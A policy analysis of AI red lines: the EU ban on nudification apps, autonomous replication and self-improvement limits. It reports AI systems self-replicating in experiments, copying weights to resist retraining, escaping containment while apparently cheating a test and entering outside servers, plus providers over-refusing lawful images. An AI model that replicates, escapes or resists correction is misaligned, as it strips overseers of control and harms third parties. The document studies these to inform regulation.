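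The ban is harder to apply to a company whose filters are serious but imperfect. OpenAI and Google block requests for nudes of real people, but Köver notes that users can get around the blocks. Under the preamble, providers should anticipate circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, which must include rewording a request. One successful trick wouldn't show that the safeguards were inadequate, but failing to fix it for weeks after someone had reported it probably would, because the test includes a duty to correct misuse.

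If a general-purpose system breaches the ban, Köver understands the ban to apply only to the part that generates the forbidden material. The statute refers to the whole system, but a provider could normally end the breach by switching off image editing, and a regulator would have little reason to demand more.

### Open weights

The 2026 test is hardest to apply to open-weight models. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis examined sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes. Each site's operator is responsible as the provider of its own system. The original developer's responsibility is less clear. The ban covers AI systems, so a developer can argue that it published only a model, which becomes a system when somebody adds an interface.

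If that argument fails, the outcome depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Some open image models have come with a filter in separate code, which a user can disable by changing a line or two. Disabling such a filter is hardly significant, so the developer would have released a system that foreseeably produces nudes. If the developer had instead left nudes out of the training data, a user would need to collect pictures and retrain the model, which is more likely to count as significant. The test therefore favours safeguards built into the model over ones added afterwards. However, retraining gets easier every year, so a modification that is significant now may not be in 2028.

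The duty to correct misuse is lighter for open releases, because the preamble lets it depend on how the developer distributed the system, and nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded. But this means developers have less duty to correct misuse when their mistakes last longer. It would make sense to expect more of these developers before release, and the word "reasonable" leaves a regulator room to do so.

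The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which Köver cites, warns against holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others, because this would cripple independent research and leave the market to the companies that already dominate it. According to Köver, the new rules address this by treating a deliberately modified model, such as one without its safeguards, as a new system and holding the person who modified it liable. This is fair when a business sells the unlocked version, but it achieves little when someone posts that version anonymously or keeps it on a laptop for private use.

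### What counts as adequate

The Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans on 2 December and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* presents them as a complement to the 2025 guidelines. The ban began to apply on the day the draft was published, so companies had to decide whether their safeguards were adequate without final guidance on what "adequate" means.

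The statute doesn't define adequate safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden material. But Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" it. Suppose users make 100,000 attempts a day and a filter stops 999 of every 1,000. The system would still produce 100 illegal images daily. A company could reasonably believe this reduction met the standard in the preamble and still lose in court on the wording of Article 5.

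Euronews reported that all providers must prove their systems meet the safety standards. The word "demonstrably" implies that a provider should have test results to show an inspector, but paragraph 1a doesn't explicitly put the burden of proof on the provider.

One argument for leaving the standard open is that a fixed pass rate would give a company no reason to improve once it had reached it, and a fixed list of filters would go out of date, as the annex of AI techniques would have. If adequacy is tied to the state of the art, a safeguard that is good enough in 2026 can become inadequate in 2028 without an amendment. But the companies with the largest safety teams mostly determine the state of the art, and a small firm may not know how far it has fallen behind.

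Published tests could remove much of the uncertainty. A regulator could specify how many attempts an evaluator should make, in which languages and with which known tricks, and revise these requirements every year. It would need to keep some of the tricks secret, since developers would otherwise block only the tricks being tested. A company that passed would have good evidence that its safeguards were adequate, though it would still have to respond to new reports of misuse.

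### Offshore sites and thin enforcement

The ban applies to foreign companies that offer their systems to people in the EU, but a regulator in Bonn or Rome can't easily collect a fine from an anonymous operator overseas. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, argue that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The 46 women are about one in six women MEPs. These figures include people for whom only an old search result remained. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online.

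Another 22 appeared on what Shultz and colleagues call gateway sites, which put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool. These sites aren't AI systems, so the ban doesn't cover them. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend the ban to them and to the misuse of open-weight models.

The fines are also less of a deterrent to small operators because, as Jarovsky points out, the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is lower. A site that takes in €2 million a year therefore risks at most €140,000, which its owner might regard as a cost of doing business.

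Cutting a nudification service off from its customers would hurt it more than fining it. The sites that Mantzarlis examined rely on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and the platform behind one of them had advertised on Meta. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used its DSA powers to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. These were only requests for information, but the Commission thinks app stores are often the main way people find the apps, so removing the apps from stores could achieve more than a fine. Shultz and colleagues propose adding legal duties for payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars.

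With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office enforces the ban against systems, such as Grok, whose provider or another company in the same group also built the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities enforce it against most other systems, including nudification sites that run on someone else's model.

Some of those authorities weren't ready. While lawmakers were still discussing the ban, a regulator in Luxembourg told Tech Policy Press that it had the skills to enforce the Act but not yet the legal power (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*). A week before the start date, 81 MEPs demanded in a letter that the Commission enforce the ban actively instead of waiting for complaints. According to a press release from the Greens, whose members initiated the letter, Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no basis for enforcement (Grüne, 2026).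 Austria should have named an authority by August 2025.

None of this is a strong argument against the wording, because an offshore operator would ignore a technique-based ban just as easily. However, the wording does affect what intermediaries can do. An app store can recognise an app that advertises undressing people, but it cannot judge whether a general image editor's filters are adequate.

### Lawful pictures

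The legislators acknowledged that a ban on pictures also restricts expression. They argued that the restriction is proportionate because the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people made without their consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards from providers whose systems have another purpose.

The ban has no exception for satire, art or journalism. An artist acting professionally breaks it if she uses AI to make a photorealistic nude of a president as a comment on his vanity. The legislators imply that she can draw a caricature instead, since the ban doesn't cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. This seems right to the extent that the realism causes the harm, though some satire works because it looks real.

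A larger problem may be that providers refuse more than the law requires. The ban allows nudes of invented people, medical images of patients who have consented, and art in which nobody is recognisable. A filter can detect nudity fairly easily, but it can't determine from a face whether the person exists or has consented. A provider facing a fine of 7% of its turnover therefore has a strong incentive to block all realistic nudity, and a nurse who wants a picture for a leaflet on breast examination may be unable to make one with any mainstream tool.

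The law can't fully prevent overcaution, because it sets a minimum for safeguards but no maximum. Still, the large providers were already blocking such requests before the ban, so it probably adds less overcaution than a similar rule would in a field where companies had few restrictions.

### Extending the test to manipulation and social scoring

The safeguards test suits nudification because people can usually tell whether a picture shows a naked person, and software can check this before the user receives it. The picture doesn't reveal whether the person consented, but a general-purpose provider can avoid that question by refusing to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph, which loses it little legitimate business.

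With social scoring, there is no such output to look for. When the landlord's assistant advises him to reject an applicant, the advice looks the same whether it relies on unpaid rent or on party photographs. Whether the ban applies also depends on how he then treats her, which the provider never sees. An inspector could send the assistant a few hundred similar requests to check that it declines them, which would stop the crudest cases. But a landlord could still ask for a neutral summary and draw his own conclusions. Blocking summaries would also stop an employer from using the assistant to read up on a candidate's published work.

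Manipulation is difficult for a different reason, since a single message may be innocent even when it is part of a manipulative pattern. But a tester can look for patterns, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps. The emotional tactics they found were frequent enough to be a reproducible outcome on any reasonable reading. Such a test could still miss models like those of Williams and colleagues, which targeted a few susceptible users. Manipulation also has no established filter comparable to a nudity filter, so the phrase "state of the art" would give a provider little guidance.

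Covert identification is a better candidate for a similar ban. When a user uploads a photograph of a marcher and asks who she is, the purpose is clear from the request, and the forbidden output is a name. A law could ban covert identification by any means, make users liable for their own purpose, and require providers to have adequate safeguards against it. This would cover the chatbot that identifies someone from a hand-painted jacket, which the technique-based wording did not cover, without banning every model able to do it. Journalists and rescuers would still need exceptions.

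The amendment could also affect how courts read the older bans. A chatbot company accused of enabling social scoring might argue that legislators in 2026 chose to hold providers responsible for foreseeable misuse only under points (ba) and (bb). The Commission could reply, with good reason, that paragraph 1a limits the new bans rather than extending them, because it provides that supplying a system is "only prohibited" in the situations it describes. On that reading, the older bans have no such limit, so a provider whose excellent safeguards failed would be better protected under the new points than under the original eight.

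## Defining a red line on autonomous replication

The ban on intimate images makes providers responsible for what customers do with their models. A red line on autonomous replication concerns what a model might do without any customer asking, so there may be no human purpose for a court to examine. Nobody can fine a model, so the rule has to bind the people who build or run the model. It could forbid them to build a model that can replicate, penalise them if their model does replicate, or require safeguards that stop it from replicating. The main proposals don't always make clear which of these they would do.

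### The main proposals

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories of the resulting statement. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm.

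The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that an AI system must not "be able to copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and any "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities" that the system creates.

The words "be able to" make this a capability threshold, but the condition about approval is hard to apply to an ability. A model that can copy itself when told to can presumably take the same steps without being told. The condition makes more sense if it means that people must control something the model needs to copy itself, such as the password to the servers. On that reading, the red line requires a safeguard. IDAIS also calls for developers to show that the red lines "will not be crossed", which is a prediction about a system's behavior rather than a limit on its abilities.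 IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* calls for developers to demonstrate this to their national authorities.

In September 2025, Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary (Global Call for AI Red Lines press release, 2025). It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported more than 200 signatories at the launch, including senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but expected the call to be difficult to put into practice.

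The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line. One of its examples would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This wording addresses the developer directly and omits the Beijing statement's reference to assistance, but it still restricts what a system is able to do.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines nevertheless lists the example under "AI behaviors", which it explains as "what the AI systems can do". But a system may be able to do something and never do it. The World Economic Forum (2025) uses "behaviour" more strictly when it gives "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a behavioural red line, since a system must actually replicate to cross it.

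Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in September that AI which "escapes its testing environment" is "too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He treats the escape as proof that the system is too capable.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | A system able to copy itself without human approval and assistance | Ability, or a missing safeguard if people must control a necessary step |
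| Global Call, replication example | Developing or deploying a system capable of replicating without authorisation | Ability |
| Global Call, termination example | Developing a system that people can't shut down at once after losing control of it | Missing safeguard |
| World Economic Forum | Engaging in unauthorised self-replication | Act |
| Türk | AI that escapes its testing environment | Act, as evidence of ability |

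### Where the Global Call stands

With less than four weeks before the deadline, governments have not reached the agreement that the Global Call asked for. The Call's organisers had hoped that the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, would produce a document with clear and verifiable red lines. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the initiatives that Secretary-General António Guterres announced there, which concern child safety, training and expertise, a global fund, and the environmental effects of AI.

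Governments came somewhat closer to defining a red line in September. More than 20 leaders and ministers, including those of Germany, Canada and Singapore, signed the Finnish president's statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and possibly an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement doesn't specify any threshold or propose a ban if one is crossed.

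The United States opposes going much further. At the Security Council two days later, a White House adviser warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). In November, six countries and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call, in which the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it contains no shared risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA, which manages the Global Call with The Future Society, said the Paris Call was too weak.

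On 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments could meet his timetable and still finish almost a year after the Global Call's deadline. The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation meant agreeing on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. The Global Call's organisers have meanwhile turned much of their attention to recursive self-improvement.

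Leaving the red lines undefined probably helped the campaign gather signatures, because people could sign without agreeing on what counts as replication. But a government that wanted to adopt the replication example would first have to decide what counts.

### Replication and ordinary copying

Companies copy AI models constantly. A script that backs up a model's files every night isn't replication, because the AI system does nothing and the copy doesn't run. When many people use a chatbot at once, its provider's software may start hundreds more copies without anyone approving each one. These copies do run, but a separate program starts them, following rules the company wrote.

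An agent with permission to start more instances of itself is harder to classify. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to check 40 files, and it starts ten copies of itself to share the work. If "explicit human approval" means that a person must approve each copy, many ordinary products break the rule, but if clicking "accept" once is enough, an agent could start a million copies. A better rule would let the operator set how many copies may run, where, and for how long, and would treat any copies outside those limits as unapproved.

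Such limits matter even for agents with innocent tasks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that gave models access to a cluster of servers and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate. An agent that has to keep a service running may start another copy of itself because that is a sensible way to do its job, and whether the copy is unauthorised depends on what the operator allowed.

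The clearest case of autonomous replication is a model that gets its own servers and money. It might earn money from freelance programming, rent a server under a false name and install a copy of itself there. Switching off the original would not stop the copy, which the operator has not approved and may not be able to find.

A definition also has to specify what the system must copy. A language model consists of weights, the numbers set in training, and needs other software, called a harness, to run commands. Air and colleagues count the weights, the harness and the prompt as parts of a copy. In some of their experiments, however, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of transferring them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. The copy was equally good, but a ban on systems that transfer their own weights would not have covered this method.

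A definition of replication can also be too broad. It could cover malicious prompts that spread from one AI email assistant to the next, as Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated in 2024. These prompts multiply, but each assistant still runs on its own provider's model, and the provider can block the prompts. Calling this replication would apply a rule meant for loss of control to an ordinary computer security problem.

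The references to human approval leave a more serious gap, because a criminal who tells a model to break into other people's computers and spread has explicitly approved it. Air and colleagues treat this as one of two main dangers, alongside a model that spreads on its own initiative, and it may well happen first. The rule should therefore also require consent from the computers' owners.

A functional definition could say that an AI system replicates autonomously when it sets up a running copy of itself, or of a system with similar abilities, unless both its operator and the computers' owner have agreed to the copy. This excludes the nightly backup, the busy chatbot and the programmer's ten assistants. It covers the model on the rented server, because the hosting company agreed to the copy but the operator didn't. It doesn't cover someone who honestly rents a thousand servers and fills them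 with copies. Other rules would have to address that if it became a problem.

### What experiments have measured

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published a study called *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They connected two open-weight models to software that let them run commands on a computer, and told them to replicate. An attempt counted as a success if it produced a separate, working copy. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 succeeded in 50% of attempts, and Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 succeeded in 90%.

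The usual objection is that the set-up made the task easy. The models' weights were already on a computer the agent was allowed to use, so it only had to find the files, copy them and start a second instance. System administrators do this with a short script. The agent did not have to get past a company's security, pay for a server or hide from anyone.

That objection is strong against the title's implication that AI could already escape, but weaker against the claim about the red line. The Beijing statement doesn't mention security, money or concealment. If the statement is read literally, a model that can copy itself on its own computer without assistance can do what it forbids. The objection therefore applies at least as much to the wording of the red line as to the paper.

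The UK government's AI Security Institute tried to cover the missing parts with RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in April 2025. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of a company, installing them on another computer, and keeping the copy running. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last, and the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replication.

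RepliBench tested these skills separately. A model that passes every test can still fail when it has to use all the skills in order, because a small early mistake may ruin the later steps.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade combined several of the steps in one test. An agent had to gain control of a second server that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, install a model there, and get the new copy to answer questions. They ran more than 1,000 experiments with different models, prompts and servers. The table shows results on the first server.

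| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, ignoring refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
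| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

In the tests where the rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, the researchers had the Claude and GPT models install a copy of Qwen3.5-122B rather than themselves, because those models' weights stay on their developers' servers. Under the Beijing wording, installing another model counts only if the new system has "similar or greater abilities", and Qwen did much worse than Opus 4.6 on this same task. The two Qwen models did install copies of themselves, at lower rates.

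In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a server in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, and that copy continued to Finland and then India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

The researchers had given the agent each server's address and had made the servers easy to break into, with no monitoring or other defences. Each server also had the expensive chips that a large model needs. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding and breaking into such servers on the real internet. Developers have released stronger models since May, so this obstacle is probably smaller now.

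All these studies measure whether a model can replicate when told to, and provide much less evidence about whether it would try without being told to. Air and colleagues report that success on the AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that the institute saw no spontaneous attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues provoked attempts by training Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, the model tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

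### How often a model must succeed

A legal threshold has to turn results like these into a yes or a no. Suppose replication takes five steps: getting access to a server, transferring the files, installing the software, starting the copy and keeping it running. If a model completes each step 80% of the time, and success at one step doesn't affect the others, it completes all five in 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of attempts. A developer could reasonably report that this model can't replicate reliably.

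If a model succeeds in 33% of its attempts to replicate autonomously, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.67¹⁰, or about 2%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 98%, and one success may be enough to lose control of the copies. This model is far above a threshold of "succeeds at least once in ten", even though it is below a threshold of "succeeds in most attempts".

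GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both scored 33%, so this difference already matters for real models. It matters even more for weak models such as Claude Opus 4, which succeeded in only two of 36 runs but at that rate would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

A regulator should use the success rate per attempt if someone notices the first failed attempt and shuts the model down. If failures go unnoticed, or if thousands of people run the model, the chance of at least one success across all attempts matters more.

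Real attempts are also less independent than this calculation assumes. A model might score 33% because it always succeeds on one kind of server and always fails on two others. Ten attempts on either of those two would all fail. Tests should therefore vary the servers as well as repeat the attempts.

It is much harder to prove that a model can't replicate, which is roughly what the Beijing statement would require of developers. GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 runs that it didn't refuse. But at 95% confidence, 85 failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3.5%, which would mean a 30% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. To show that this chance is below 1%, a developer would need about 3,000 failures in a row. Even then, the result would hold only for the conditions tested, and only if the model was trying. The Beijing statement has a separate red line against systems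 that can consistently mislead their designers about such abilities.

Counting refusals as failures also makes a large difference, lowering GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to 15%. Someone who wants to know how often an ordinary customer's request would succeed should count them. A regulator concerned about theft or retraining should leave them out, because whoever obtains the model can train it not to refuse. A threshold for open-weight models should certainly leave them out.

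A definition of "able to replicate" therefore needs to specify a success rate, a number of attempts and an environment. For example, a law could cover any model with at least a 50% chance of producing a working copy in ten attempts, not counting refusals, on servers with current security updates and ordinary monitoring. Drink-driving laws also rely on a number and a specified test, although lawyers may find this odd in a prohibition.

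The environment is the most important of the three. If it is as easy as Fudan's, the ban covers every good coding agent, because people buy such agents to do things like copy files and start programs. Researchers can't safely or legally test models in an environment as hard as the real internet, so the first clear evidence that a model has crossed that line might be an actual escape.

### How companies changed their thresholds

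The Global Call cites the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as evidence that companies have begun to put behavioural red lines into practice. These company policies link a model's abilities to precautions. However, all three companies have moved away from their original replication thresholds.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, treated a 50% overall success rate on a list of tasks as an early sign of autonomous replication. A model that reached this rate would trigger the company's third level of safeguards, ASL-3. The second version, from October 2024, turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead Anthropic to test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards, but would no longer trigger them automatically. According to Air and colleagues, the third version, from 2026, removed replication from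 the ASL-3 thresholds.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, included replication under "model autonomy", one of four risks it tracked. One way a model could reach the most serious level was by being able to survive and replicate profitably in the outside world with minimal human instruction. In April 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a list of "research categories", which it said could lead to severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, such as being plausible and measurable. Air and colleagues point out that replication therefore no longer affects whether OpenAI can release a model.

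Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 came closest to a functional definition. Its autonomy threshold described a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on hardware it rented. The February 2025 version dropped this threshold and added others for deception. A model reaches these if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further precautions, the company could not rule out the model undermining human control. The new thresholds depend on both a model's abilities and the absence of safeguards, and they would cover a model that evades control without copying itself.

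The best argument for these changes is that replication alone does little harm. A weak model that copies itself is a nuisance, like an ordinary computer virus, while a strong one is dangerous because of what its copies can do, such as hacking or designing weapons. The frameworks set separate limits for some of those abilities. As models became better at routine computer work, a replication threshold would also have applied to more and more useful products, without distinguishing them from dangerous ones.

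Replication makes any other danger from a model harder to stop. A company can switch off a harmful model on its own servers, but it can't switch off copies running on 50 other servers in 12 countries. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, argued in November 2024 that this "rogue replication" was a distinct threat and found no decisive barrier to it happening on a large scale.

Critics also object to how the companies made the changes. *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026), which the Global Call's organisers published with another group, complains that today "the companies set, measure, and judge their own limits". The complaint is about self-improvement, but it applies equally to replication. Anthropic removed the threshold in the same year that one of its models scored 81% on Palisade's test. Nothing suggests that the company acted because of such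 results, and it first weakened the threshold much earlier. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a limit because it learned more about the risk or because it found the limit inconvenient. A public regulator could also change the threshold, but it would have to publish its reasons and might have to defend them in court.

### Applying the wordings to the 2026 incidents

The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, which ended with a break-in at Hugging Face, is a real case for testing these wordings. Stan attributes the break-in to two models. According to the Center on International Cooperation, a UN scientific panel described a swarm of agents that coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Both accounts could be right, since many agents can run on the same model at once. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed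 a government database of health statistics.

A ban on the act of replicating would probably not have applied. Neither account describes the models installing themselves on Hugging Face's servers. The swarm might count as replication if the agents had started further copies of themselves without permission, but the accounts don't indicate whether they did. A ban on entering outside computers without permission would have applied to both incidents. Türk's wording would have applied to the July escape, but not to a model that did the same damage after its developer had given it internet access.

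If a rule bans acts, investigators can usually establish what happened from computer records, without arguing over success rates. But the ban takes effect only after the escape, when it may be too late to recover the copies. It also makes a developer liable for something it did not choose to do. Many legal systems already treat owners of dangerous animals this way, holding them responsible for an escape however careful they were.

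A ban on ability would have applied earlier. One of the Beijing red lines forbids systems able to carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and models that can exploit an unknown software flaw and break into a technology company may well have that ability. But developers run security tests partly to find out whether a model can do such things. If the law banned developing any model with the ability, developers would be breaking it as soon as a test showed that their model had it, and they might then test less. A more sensible rule would require developers to contain the model after such a result.

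An intent test would have been the least useful. OpenAI did not intend its models to escape. As far as anyone can tell from their behaviour, the models were trying to cheat on a test, so a rule against systems that aim to replicate or escape human control would not have covered them either. Intent is even less useful if the developer has misinformed the model. Suppose researchers tell a model that all the computers it can reach are simulated, but have connected the test to the internet by mistake. If the model breaks into a real hospital while apparently trying only to complete an exercise, the hospital suffers the same damage as it would from an intentional attack.

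A red line based on absent containment fits the July incident best. A rule could require developers to keep any model that exceeds a replication or hacking threshold in an environment it can't leave, regardless of the model's goals. This resembles the safeguards test in the ban on intimate images. An inspector could check the environment before anything went wrong, and a developer would know what to build.

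OpenAI could argue that its containment was adequate because the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. That argument might succeed for an ordinary product under a standard of reasonable care. It is less convincing for a laboratory testing models that can find unknown flaws, because the laboratory should assume they will find some. Such a laboratory could run the most dangerous tests on computers with no physical connection to the internet. This would make some tests less realistic, and developers would probably complain that it slowed them down, but these drawbacks seem modest compared with a break-in at another company.

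Such a rule would not fit easily into Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, because the Act exempts most research and testing before release. The July escape happened during that stage. *Statement on RSI 2026* would close this gap by requiring developers to show an independent authority that their most capable systems are safe, including systems they use only internally.

Containment also does nothing about models that anyone can already download. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single chip that, according to Air and colleagues, costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. Its developer can't contain downloaded copies, and a ban on its abilities wouldn't recall them. For such models, the law can still punish anyone who lets one run uncontrolled, and require hosting companies to look for unauthorised copies and shut them down.

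## Defining limits on recursive self-improvement and superintelligence

Computer records usually show when a model escapes or copies itself, but recursive self-improvement may happen gradually, without any single event that marks it. AI systems write a little more of a company's code each month, then plan some of its experiments, and may eventually build successors that nobody at the company directs or understands. Many researchers fear that this would soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, and that people could not stop it once it existed.

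A ban that applies only once a system performs the prohibited function might apply too late. This is a strong argument for defining the ban by something cruder that an inspector can check earlier, such as the amount of computing power or the research method.

### Proposals that name the function

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. On 24 September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Four days later, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) made the same demand on behalf of the Future of Life Institute.

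These proposals name no method, so a new way of building AI would not make them obsolete. But they don't specify when a company has exceeded the limit. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as "AI that can build itself", which could mean anything from writing some of the code to running the whole project. The September statement calls for governments to turn the companies' own limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify. That is a reasonable starting point, although companies have already weakened or dropped their limits on replication.

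Superintelligence is even harder to test for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to show how the prohibition could work. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", a capability that no inspector could safely test.

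The draft therefore adds a presumption that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and exceeds the treaty's technical limits is trying to build superintelligence. The technical limits determine who has broken the treaty, whose purpose is set out in the functional definition.

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training it. A regulator can still shut down a nudification site a month after overlooking it, but may not get a second chance to stop a superintelligence.

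This argument is weaker if self-improvement turns out to be slow. Regulators could then spend several years watching AI take over research and tighten the rules as they learned more. But they could only plan on this if they knew in advance that it would be slow, and Scher and colleagues think AI could go from automating research to far exceeding people within months or a few years.

### Limits on training compute

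Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings it under the Act's rules for the most advanced models. The threshold triggers scrutiny but doesn't forbid anything, and the provider can try to rebut the presumption.

MIRI's draft treaty uses compute for an actual ban:

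- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may train an existing model further with more than 10²³.
- Any training above 10²² requires advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Nobody may keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, so the draft combines a technique-based ban with function-based exemptions.

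The cap is a number, which leaves less to argue about than a phrase like "dangerous AI", and it is deliberately set below what developers already do. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues cite arms control as a precedent. A 1922 naval treaty made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships, and a 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

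The right threshold is much less clear. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four specify thresholds, and their outright bans start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because, they acknowledge, nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model.

The limit on chips is meant to make secret training too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. If they average half that speed, they need four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is probably slow enough. But they need less than five months to reach the 10²³ limit on further training, so someone who already had a strong model could secretly train it past that limit within half a year.

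### How quickly a compute limit decays

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. With a sixfold gain each year, a result that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need 10²⁵ / 6², or about 2.8 × 10²³, in two years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁴ is enough |
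|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 7 months |

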